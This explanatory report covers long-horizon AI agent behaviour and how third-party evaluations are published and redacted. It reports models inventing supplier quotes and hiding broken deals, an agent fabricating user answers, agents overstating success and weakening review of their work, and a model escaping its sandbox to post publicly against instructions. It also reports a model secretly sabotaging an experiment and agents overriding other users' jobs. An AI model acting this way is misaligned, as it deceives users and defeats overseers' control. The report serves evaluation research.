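In early 2025, agents sometimes failed long before the end of a long task. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had models run the first version of Andon Labs' simulated vending-machine business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered stock from suppliers competently in its best run, but in its shortest run it failed to stock the machine, looked for a support team that did not exist and announced that the business had closed. When the simulation kept charging fees, the model sent emergency emails about them.

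Arike and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to move away from its instructed goal over time. Their agents managed a simulated stock portfolio with a goal such as maximising profit, while news and messages pushed them towards the opposite goal. All the agents drifted more in long runs that applied this pressure and required them to adapt. The researchers also found evidence that agents become more likely to copy earlier patterns as the record of a run grows.

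Newer models drift much less on the same test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) reran it with models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They scored drift from 0 to 1. For an agent that has invested its whole budget, the score is the share of its money in stocks that serve the wrong goal. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini stayed at zero, apart from minor fluctuations.

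Vending-machine scores have risen too. The current version of the benchmark, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the best average balance in spring 2026 was $7,204, and the top models used their tools consistently throughout. TechFeed gives about $11,182 for Claude Opus 5 in July. The best agents now seem to stay coherent for a simulated year, but they are not very good at the job. Claude Opus 5's balance was 18% of the $63,000 that Andon Labs thinks a strong human strategy could earn. In *AutoVend* (2026), where agents manage a network of machines and pay for every restocking visit, four of five agents did worse than a rule-based program.

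A coherent agent can also keep up misconduct for longer. In Vending-Bench Arena, where agents compete with each other, TechFeed reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. It hid one of these breaches from its partner, Kimi K3, for a week. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 invented competing quotes in negotiations with suppliers and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs. Some of the agreements seem to have been price-fixing deals, so breaking them was not clearly worse than keeping them, but the invented quotes are harder to excuse.

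### Growing and shortened context

An agent chooses each action based on its context, which is the text it can currently see, including its instructions and a record of what it has done. As the record grows, the instructions make up a smaller share of the context, and the agent may imitate its earlier actions.

Menon and colleagues tested whether models continue another model's drift by letting GPT-4o-mini drift from its goal for 30 steps and then having a different model take over for ten more. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had not drifted on their own, but they continued GPT-4o-mini's drift. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning turned on, usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently followed their instructions. GPT-5-mini needed a prompt that explicitly told it to use its whole budget, including money already in stocks, so some apparent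 drift may come from unclear instructions. The researchers ran each experiment with only ten random seeds, and all of these models are at least a year old. The results are therefore better evidence that a history of drift can influence a model than of which models resist it.

In a long enough run, the record no longer fits in the context window, so the scaffold has to cut or condense it. Vending-Bench 2 limits the context to 69,000 tokens, while a full run uses many millions, so the agent cannot see most of what it has done unless it took notes. Trimming may remove bad examples that the agent would otherwise copy, but it may also remove a restriction the user set on the first day.

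Better training can reduce this drift. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs. OpenAI trained a model specifically to remember them, and that model stayed aligned for longer. In this case, what looked like a change of goals was at least partly a failure to remember instructions.

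Users add to the problem because they rarely state all their requirements at the start. *When the Specification Emerges* (Yan, Chen and Zhang, 2026) measures this effect with a benchmark built from 20 recent machine-learning papers. The benchmark compares how faithfully a coding agent implements a design when it gets the full specification at once and when it learns the details over a long session. Most coding benchmarks provide everything at the start, so they cannot detect an agent that forgets what it agreed to earlier in a session.

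### Saved notes and lasting side effects

An agent with persistent memory can save a mistake that agents in later sessions treat as fact. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of real coding sessions, describes an agent meant to interview a user about design choices. The question tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented all 16 answers and saved them in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The user noticed only because no questions had appeared. In an unattended deployment, the agents might have built on those decisions for days.

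Problems tend to continue from one session to the next. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined consecutive coding sessions in the same project. When developers had to correct the agent in one session, they had to do so again in the next session 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without problems. Memory could explain this, but so could some projects being harder and some developers complaining more.

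An agent's past actions can also affect its later work without any notes, by changing its surroundings. In another experiment by Menon and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini built a portfolio mainly to keep emissions low, and newer models then took it over with profit as the new goal. Most put new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently brought the whole portfolio in line with the new goal within ten steps. The other models did worse when the low-emissions phase had lasted 32 steps than when it had lasted 16. An evaluator who starts every attempt with an empty portfolio would not observe this failure to sell inherited stocks.

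Small side effects can add up, especially when many agents produce them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents sharing a system that could run only a limited number of jobs. The agents left background programs running, and these requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

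### Pressure from repeated failure

Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded to failure by giving up on its business. A more recent worry is that agents will keep going when they should stop. OpenAI reports that its earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, but that a newer model, built to work for very long periods, often kept looking for a way out. In one internal test, it searched for an hour, found a weakness in the sandbox and posted its results on a public website, although its user had told it to post them only on the company's messaging system.

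A test that stopped after half an hour would have missed the model leaving its sandbox, and a test that limited the number of attempts could have missed it too. Evaluators often set such limits to save money, and the limits do little harm in most capability tests. In a propensity test, however, a limit can stop the agent just before it does something wrong.

Persistence also makes these models useful. The same OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, which it could hardly have done if it had stopped at the first obstacle. Evaluators therefore need to distinguish agents that keep trying permitted methods from those that start trying forbidden ones.

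### Teams of agents

Agents in a long deployment are likely to work with other agents, and a model that behaves well alone may behave worse in a team. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (*Aligning AI Teams*, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. They did this for five Claude models, running each arrangement about 30 times per model.

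In one task, agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They could not meet both goals, so they had to decide which mattered more. Teams running on Claude Mythos Preview had a detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the same model working alone, which means they missed about 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients in the test set. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6.

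Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to somebody else. The manager gave each coder one part of the software. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished system on real data, so fewer discovered that it missed patients, and those that did were less likely to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the system, found the harm and tried to fix it.

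That calculation cannot prove that these behaviours caused the gap, but the effects of the remedies support that explanation. Neither ordinary code review nor review focused on safety reliably helped. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change anyone's work, raised the average score by 26 points. When the manager also wrote a safety specification at the start, the gain was 32 points. The evidence was weaker in a second task, a news recommender, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

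A single-agent test cannot show diffusion of responsibility because the agent has nobody to leave the problem to. Evaluators can't apply a standard correction to the single-agent result because the gap varies by task. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on the sepsis task and the smallest, 3 points, on the news recommender.

### Agents that work for different people

Unlike agents on a team, which share a goal, agents that work for different users may compete for the same money, computers or appointments. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied this in *Worse Together*, using 77 scenarios across four environments. They compared one coordinator that served every user with groups in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could send messages. The table gives average results for three of the environments.

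| Shared resource | What counts as success | Opus 5: coordinator | Opus 5: separate agents | Sonnet 5: coordinator | Sonnet 5: separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight budget for AI jobs | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for merging code | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

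In the fourth environment, agents arranged group meals and trips, and the coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The causes differed between environments. With the shared budget, many agents never acted. As groups grew from four agents to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, which Opus 5 never did. Groups in which this happened usually finished more valuable work, so scoring only the group would reward this behaviour. In the group bookings, the user's request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent often paid without having read it.

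With clearer instructions, Opus 5's separate agents at the clinic reached 95.3%, above the coordinator. For the bookings, the researchers replayed failed runs and blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. With this block, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 45.5% when they were rerun without it. Many of these failures therefore look correctable, although there may be nobody who can give the same instructions to agents that belong to strangers.

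Copies of one model create another problem because they tend to make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each agent in a group of nine chose between two resources, A and B. A group could finish all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. When every agent in a group saw the same number in its prompt, all nine agents chose A in 17 of 24 groups, and no group finished all eight jobs. When the researchers redistributed the same numbers so that each group saw a mix, nine of 24 groups finished them all. Agents chose A 160 times out of 216 in one condition and 158 in the other, so evaluators who counted individual choices would have found almost no difference. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) reports a similar effect in a traffic experiment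 and recommends testing populations of agents as well as individuals.

Longer contact can also improve behaviour. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same program to rewrite, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Each model was tested in 120 runs of four hours. In every model tested, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. Yet 98% of the runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The more recent models mostly settled within two hours. A 20-minute test could have shown the sabotage but not the truce, making Mythos 5 look worse than it did over four hours.

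### Changes to the model, prompt or tools

An operator may change an agent's instructions during a deployment and expect it to follow the new ones. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) to require low emissions instead. Qwen3-235B and Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing the old goal. Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning and the GPT and Gemini models usually switched to the new one. A test that gave each model the new prompt from the start would probably not have revealed this difference.

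Replacing the model can also undo an improvement. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (28 May 2026), Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models did, and was otherwise better aligned in the simulation. Twelve days later, its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models. A business that then upgraded from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 might have got a more capable model that was less honest with suppliers. The new model would also have inherited its predecessor's notes, files and unfinished work, and neither model's predeployment tests would have covered that combination.

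New tools can matter as much, because they let an agent do things nobody tested. For example, OpenAI published its appendix on always-on agents only after Apollo's short test of Astra.

### How often agents go wrong in real use

The best public data come from coding agents. Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects between September 2024 and April 2026. They used GPT-5.4 to find cases where a developer objected to something the agent had done, and checked samples by hand. Of the 16,118 cases:

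- 38% involved breaking an explicit instruction;
- 23% involved a false or inaccurate report about the agent's own work;
- 10% involved doing more than the developer had asked.

A case could belong to more than one group. In about 90% of cases, the developer lost only time or trust, and 11 cases caused damage that was hard to reverse. The harm was limited partly because the developer was paying attention. When the logs showed how a problem ended, the agent had corrected itself without the developer complaining only 3% of the time. These figures are therefore weak evidence of how much damage the same agents would do with nobody watching.

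*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* applied stricter criteria to 8,600 sessions. In the public part of the data, agents seriously overstated their success in 1.8% of sessions and seriously weakened the monitoring or review of their work in 1.9%. If the first rate applied to an agent that began a new session every hour, the agent would seriously overstate its success about six times in two weeks.

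Researchers still know little about whether the rate rises with the length of a run. Tang and colleagues' sessions were short, with a median of three to five messages from the user. Developers objected less often to command-line agents, which they tend to leave alone for longer, than to agents built into a code editor (0.051 against 0.132 objections per message). However, each message to a command-line agent may start much more work, and a developer who isn't watching sees less to object to. Command-line agents broke explicit instructions in a larger share of cases, and when they caused damage, it more often reached systems outside the code.

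Objections per message fell over the period, which is good evidence that agents were improving, but broken instructions and inaccurate reports made up a growing share of the remaining objections. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward working code more than obedience or honesty, which are harder to measure. The growing share of these problems would be bad for long runs, because a user who returns after a week depends mostly on the agent's own report.

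There is less evidence about agents that run for weeks. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covered seven real vending machines, six models and more than 500 users. The sample is too small to estimate how often rare failures occur, and the models are old. OpenAI has described failures of its long-running model but has not published how often they occurred.

### Tests that try to reproduce a long run

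Long simulations are the most direct way to observe drift before release because they let an agent accumulate its own notes, mistakes and relationships. Vending-Bench 2 simulates a full year, but with only five runs per model. Even if all five went well, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 45%. Large groups of agents are even harder to test. Paliskara and colleagues needed about 3.4 billion tokens to run 74 of their scenarios once with separate Opus 5 agents, and running every arrangement one after another would take about 370 hours.

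Simulated time also leaves out events that the designers did not think of, and the prompt can encourage the behaviour under study. According to the profile *Andon Labs*, the company threatened to shut down the less profitable agents when it tested Mythos Preview in the Arena. Such incentives may help explain why tests disagree. According to TechFeed, Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deception among its recent models, and Andon Labs published the Arena results five days later. Anthropic's audits and the Arena differed in length, incentives and the presence of competitors, so the disagreement cannot be attributed to length alone. Running the Arena with the same prompt for one simulated week and for a simulated year would be a better test of the effect of length.

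**Starting in the middle** of a deployment costs much less than running all of it. Menon and colleagues did this using another model's transcript. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, instead told the agent that it had worked on a research project for two months and gave it old messages and files to read. These included its own objections to the next experiment and the project leader's decision to go ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11. Ten of the other models never interfered secretly in 200 runs, though many interfered openly.

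This design can show how a model responds to a difficult history, but not how likely the model is to end up with such a history on its own. The invented history may also be unconvincing. In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test. Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that produced bad behaviour and adjusted this one to particular models, so rates from this scenario cannot predict how often the behaviour would occur in real projects.

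**Replaying real usage** starts from situations that occurred. OpenAI rebuilt a few internal environments in which its long-running model had misbehaved, and reran the model with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But OpenAI notes that a replay may not produce the same action, because the model's choices are partly random and the copy of the environment is imperfect. A single replay without misbehaviour could therefore be luck. Evaluators also have to simulate what happens after the model acts differently from the original run, and a collection of known failures will not contain new ones.

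**Staged release** is the only one of these methods in which real time passes and real people respond. OpenAI let a limited group of its staff use the long-running model under monitoring, noticed failures that its predeployment tests had missed, and paused access. It then wrote new tests based on those failures, retrained the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop a session. After restoring limited access, OpenAI saw no serious attempts by the model to get round the safeguards over several weeks. It also found that better results on the new tests were associated with safer behaviour in use, which is encouraging evidence that the tests reflect how the model behaves outside them.

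The method finds failures only after they happen in the real world, and only if monitors or users notice them. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, Mowshowitz objects that a company which keeps patching each new problem is "sitting on a time bomb". The concern is reasonable, because training against known failures may remove the visible ones and leave their cause in place. OpenAI's few weeks of good results are not enough to rule this out. A stronger check would be to leave some kinds of failure out of training and see whether the model improves on those too.

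## How results are written up, redacted and used

OpenAI chose to publish its account of its long-running model. Outside evaluators decide what to report, but the developer normally reads the report first and has some control over what is published. That control varies between agreements and affects how much readers can conclude from a reassuring sentence in a system card.

### From the evaluator's notes to the public

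The evaluator starts with notes and transcripts. It alone decides what counts as a finding, but it cannot freely publish the material, because non-disclosure agreements usually cover the outputs of unreleased models.

The evaluator reports privately to the developer. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might deliberately cause harm there. METR wrote a separate private report for each company. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a page on a link-sharing site, the companies then approved the non-public evidence that could appear in the public report.

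The developer reviews the write-up next, and the terms differ most at this stage. It then publishes its system card, in which it decides how much space to give the outside work and writes the executive summary itself. The evaluator may also publish its own post, but this is not always a separate account. For example, METR's posts on Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 reproduce the text that Anthropic had reviewed for the system cards.

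METR describes the terms of each review in a note at the top of its reports, which makes them easy to compare.

| METR document | What the developer could do | What METR reported about the review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post | That approval was required |
| Frontier Risk Report (assessment in February and March 2026) | Each of four companies approved the use of its non-public evidence | Apart from cases noted in the report, nothing redacted was important to the conclusions |
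| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post | METR changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) and Claude Mythos 5.2 (November 2026) | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft | METR signed off on the final text |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment assessment (October 2026) | Anthropic could redact any part or veto publication | No redactions and only minor changes |
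| Study of AI research at Anthropic (November 2026) | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

OpenAI's legal right of approval was broader than the one it had in practice. METR explained in a footnote to its GPT-5.6 Sol report that, under an informal understanding with OpenAI, the reviewers would look for confidential information and would not judge conclusions about risk. But OpenAI could legally have stopped METR from sharing any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

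Because Anthropic could edit the Opus 5.5 summary, readers know that METR accepted every sentence but cannot tell which sentences Anthropic changed or what an earlier draft contained. METR could have refused to sign, which protects against false statements but less against milder wording or a caveat moved to the end of a paragraph.

Anthropic could have prevented publication of a review of the misalignment section in its August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that the company redacted nothing and that their conclusions did not change. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the report. The unused veto is reassuring about that one document, but such a veto may still influence an evaluator who wants to be invited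 back, and no statement about redactions would reveal that influence.

The November 2026 terms are better for readers, even though Anthropic redacted a great deal under them. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Readers who know that evidence is missing can at least give the conclusion less weight.

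### METR's study of AI research at Anthropic

Anthropic made those redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR studied the company rather than testing a model, to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

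The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked from 12 August to 29 October on estimating how fast Anthropic is improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks, whose results people or software can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

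The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research group Epoch AI designed to combine many benchmark scores into one. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's plainer summary that the company appeared to have made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

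The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only errors in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, which would exaggerate the later increase, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

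This evidence alone supports the conclusion that progress had sped up, but not that its pace had doubled. METR's central estimate also relies on material that readers cannot see.

| Question | What METR published | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | The AECI analysis and its alternatives | Key intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
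| How much of the change is due to AI? | A subjective estimate of about 80%, with comments from staff | Some of the evidence METR used to weigh competing explanations |
| Will something slow it down? | The conclusion that no clear bottleneck was holding progress back | Details of possible bottlenecks |
| What comes next? | Staff reports of "signs of life" in more autonomous AI research | Details of forecasts |

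To tell readers about these gaps, METR put a redaction summary at the top, used a table to list important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and marked other gaps where they occurred in the text. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove. METR concluded that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says more generally that some safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so the company shows it to evaluators and lets them publish reasoned conclusions.

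This is a good reason to remove details of training methods. If METR had published which changes improved Anthropic's models most, competitors could have copied them, and AI development might have accelerated further. The reason is harder to judge for the forecasts and bottlenecks, because readers do not know how specific the missing passages were. Anthropic, which had the final decision on what to remove, also had other interests at stake, since it was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

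Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, had objected to such arrangements in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that it is premature to talk of auditors "verifying" safety, because companies do not make standard claims that could be verified and researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. She adds that other experts cannot develop the missing standards without access to the evidence.

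METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to put it together. METR's team did not fully agree among themselves. Publishing the evidence might therefore not have settled the matter. But conclusions from ambiguous evidence depend more on who interprets it, and readers have only one outside interpretation, METR's.

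Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts that the report required them, and suggests that Congress should see the full version. That seems a sensible compromise, because a second group of readers with no commercial interest could check METR's reasoning without revealing anything to competitors.

Even after redaction, the report gave the public new information, including benchmark results for unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that, from public models alone, one could see a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise steady progress, as Anthropic had described it. The results for newer internal models make a lasting change in the trend more plausible.

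METR also disclosed weaknesses in its own process. Anthropic had planned to let METR check how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but ended the check before METR had reached a conclusion. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR added that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Few evaluators publish this much about themselves, so a report without such disclosures may still have had similar problems.

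### The companion review

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, including unreleased ones. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

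METR read both the public version of the August report and a private one. In the public version, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was significant but less than twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though Anthropic also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

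The public sentence was accurate on that indicator, since 1.97 is below two, but most readers would have imagined something well short of a doubling. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall. This criticism is fair, and only someone with access to the private version could have made it.

Whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold also depends on how one reads the definition. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in Anthropic's policy as two conditions:

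1. Overall progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Cotra concludes from METR's study that Anthropic has met both. Anthropic wrote in its share-offering documents that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

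METR's figures show why the two could disagree. If progress is 2.0 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. The threshold is met on Cotra's reading, since the total pace has doubled and AI is the main cause. However, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 system card referred to an "AI-attributable 2×" acceleration, which 1.8 would not reach. The baseline matters too, because METR compared recent progress with a 19-month average, whereas Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained rate.

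Anthropic's review rights have not prevented METR from criticising the company. In May, METR (2026) found the case in Anthropic's February risk report inadequate, objecting to the staff survey's small sample and coarse questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the chance that AI would greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it, which is close to what METR reported in November.

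Some of the evidence for the February report was also private. METR saw five passages left out of the public version, an internal review, some results from monitoring for acceleration, and the survey questions. Outsiders who find such a report unconvincing may therefore be missing evidence that would strengthen or weaken its case.

### What a one-sentence summary loses

Anthropic's executive summary for Opus 5.5 gives the company's own conclusions about AI research, then covers the outside work in one sentence: "External testing produced findings consistent with this determination." METR's longer text in the same system card gives a different impression of how much readers can conclude from that sentence.

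| Detail | Executive summary | METR's text |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | "External testing" | METR, under an unpaid agreement |
| Confidence | "Consistent with" Anthropic's conclusion | A preliminary evaluation |
| Question | Whether the model meets Anthropic's thresholds | Whether AI research at Anthropic was, or would now be, dramatically faster |
| Exclusions | None mentioned | No check of compliance with any threshold, and no assessment of alignment |
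| Amount of testing | Not stated | Five tasks, with API access over ten business days |

When Anthropic published the system card on 22 September, METR's other team had been studying the company's internal data for nearly six weeks. Readers could not have known that this work would soon point to a pace about twice the old rate. The later finding shows how provisional the reassurance was, but not that METR's September evaluation was careless, since that evaluation used far less information.

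Summaries can also omit which version was tested. In its sentence about Opus 5.5, Anthropic does not say which version METR tested. METR identifies the Mythos 5.2 snapshot it evaluated as the one called "Model 3 Early" in the November study, and it names the final checkpoint in its GPT-5.6 Sol report. Readers need to know the version to judge whether a result applies to the product on sale.

Readers can easily mistake the length of an evaluator's access for the length of its test runs. METR had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days, but an agent may have worked on each task for only a small part of that time. For people who plan to leave an agent working for a week, the length of the longest uninterrupted run is more useful than the length of the access period, and an evaluator could report it in a few words.

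A summary can just as easily leave out uncertainty. If it gave only METR's central estimate of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon, it would be accurate but would omit an uncertainty interval whose upper bound is more than four times its lower bound.

### Disclosure duties

The law now requires some disclosure about outside testing, but much less than METR's longer reports contain.

Under the EU Code of Practice, companies that sign the safety chapter send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each covered model. The companies include any available reports from independent outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow, and the evaluators keep control over publishing their own findings. The companies publish a summary of their report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The Code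 is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report whenever they release a new frontier model or substantially change one. The report must summarise the company's catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state how far third-party evaluators were involved. The Opus 5.5 system card refers to Anthropic's "Frontier Compliance Framework", which the company wrote to meet such requirements.

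SB 53 lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of the redactions and justify them, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The description resembles METR's redaction summaries, except that the developer writes it. The law does not require developers to publish the evaluator's words, so a sentence or two naming the evaluator and the subject of the evaluation would probably be enough to comply.

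Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments brought it close to California's law, though its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents is shorter. As of early December 2026, it was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, addresses disclosure by setting minimum conditions for independence, transparency and access in the relationship between developer and evaluator. The standard is voluntary, so an evaluator can rely on its terms only if the developer has agreed to them. An evaluator that needs access to an unreleased model is not in a strong position to insist on them.

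### Whether companies act on outside findings

Publishing evaluation results is more useful if somebody responds to them. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence that companies and governments had responded to published results.

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They narrowed these to 211 adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a credible hazard under the companies' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk.

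For each finding, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to have publicly documented the response and explicitly attributed it to the finding.

| Result | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Significant-risk findings with such a response | 25 of 179 | 14% |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 of 179 | 86% |
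| Adverse findings with documented uptake in policy | 40 of 211 | 19% |
| Adverse findings that led to binding government action | 1 of 211 | Under 1% |

The 86% figure can include findings that companies acted on. A company counts as having no response if it fixes a jailbreak after a private call from an evaluator and never mentions it, or if it describes the fix without crediting the finding. OpenAI has credited the UK and US government institutes with concrete improvements to its safeguards, but such a general acknowledgement would be hard to match to a particular finding. Some problems that evaluators report before release never become public because the developer corrects them first. Outside testing works best in these cases, but a study of published reports will tend to miss them.

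A documented response does not guarantee that the fix worked. The researchers selected hazards using the companies' own frameworks, so a company could not easily dismiss them as somebody else's priorities. The study is strong evidence that outsiders usually cannot tell what a company did about a serious finding, but weak evidence about how often the company did nothing.

The researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. The easiest of these to adopt would be a short table in each system card listing every serious finding by outside evaluators and what the developer did about it. Companies could leave out details that would help an attacker and still record that they made a change.

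### A checklist for reading a published summary

- **Who wrote the text?** A developer's paraphrase deserves less weight than an evaluator's own report. A jointly edited summary falls between the two, even when it appears on the evaluator's website.
- **Could the developer edit, redact or block it?** Look for a note on independence. If there is none, assume that the developer had at least a right of review.
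- **Did any important evidence go missing?** The most useful statement is one about whether the conclusions depend on redacted material. Silence does not mean that nobody redacted anything.
- **What did the evaluator ask?** Compare its question with the company's claim beside it. A result about research ability is not a result about honesty or misuse.
- **Which version did it test, and when?** Check whether it was the final checkpoint, whether safeguards were on, and how much time passed before publication.
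- **How much evidence came from the developer?** Separate what the evaluator measured from what the company told it, and see whether anyone verified the latter.
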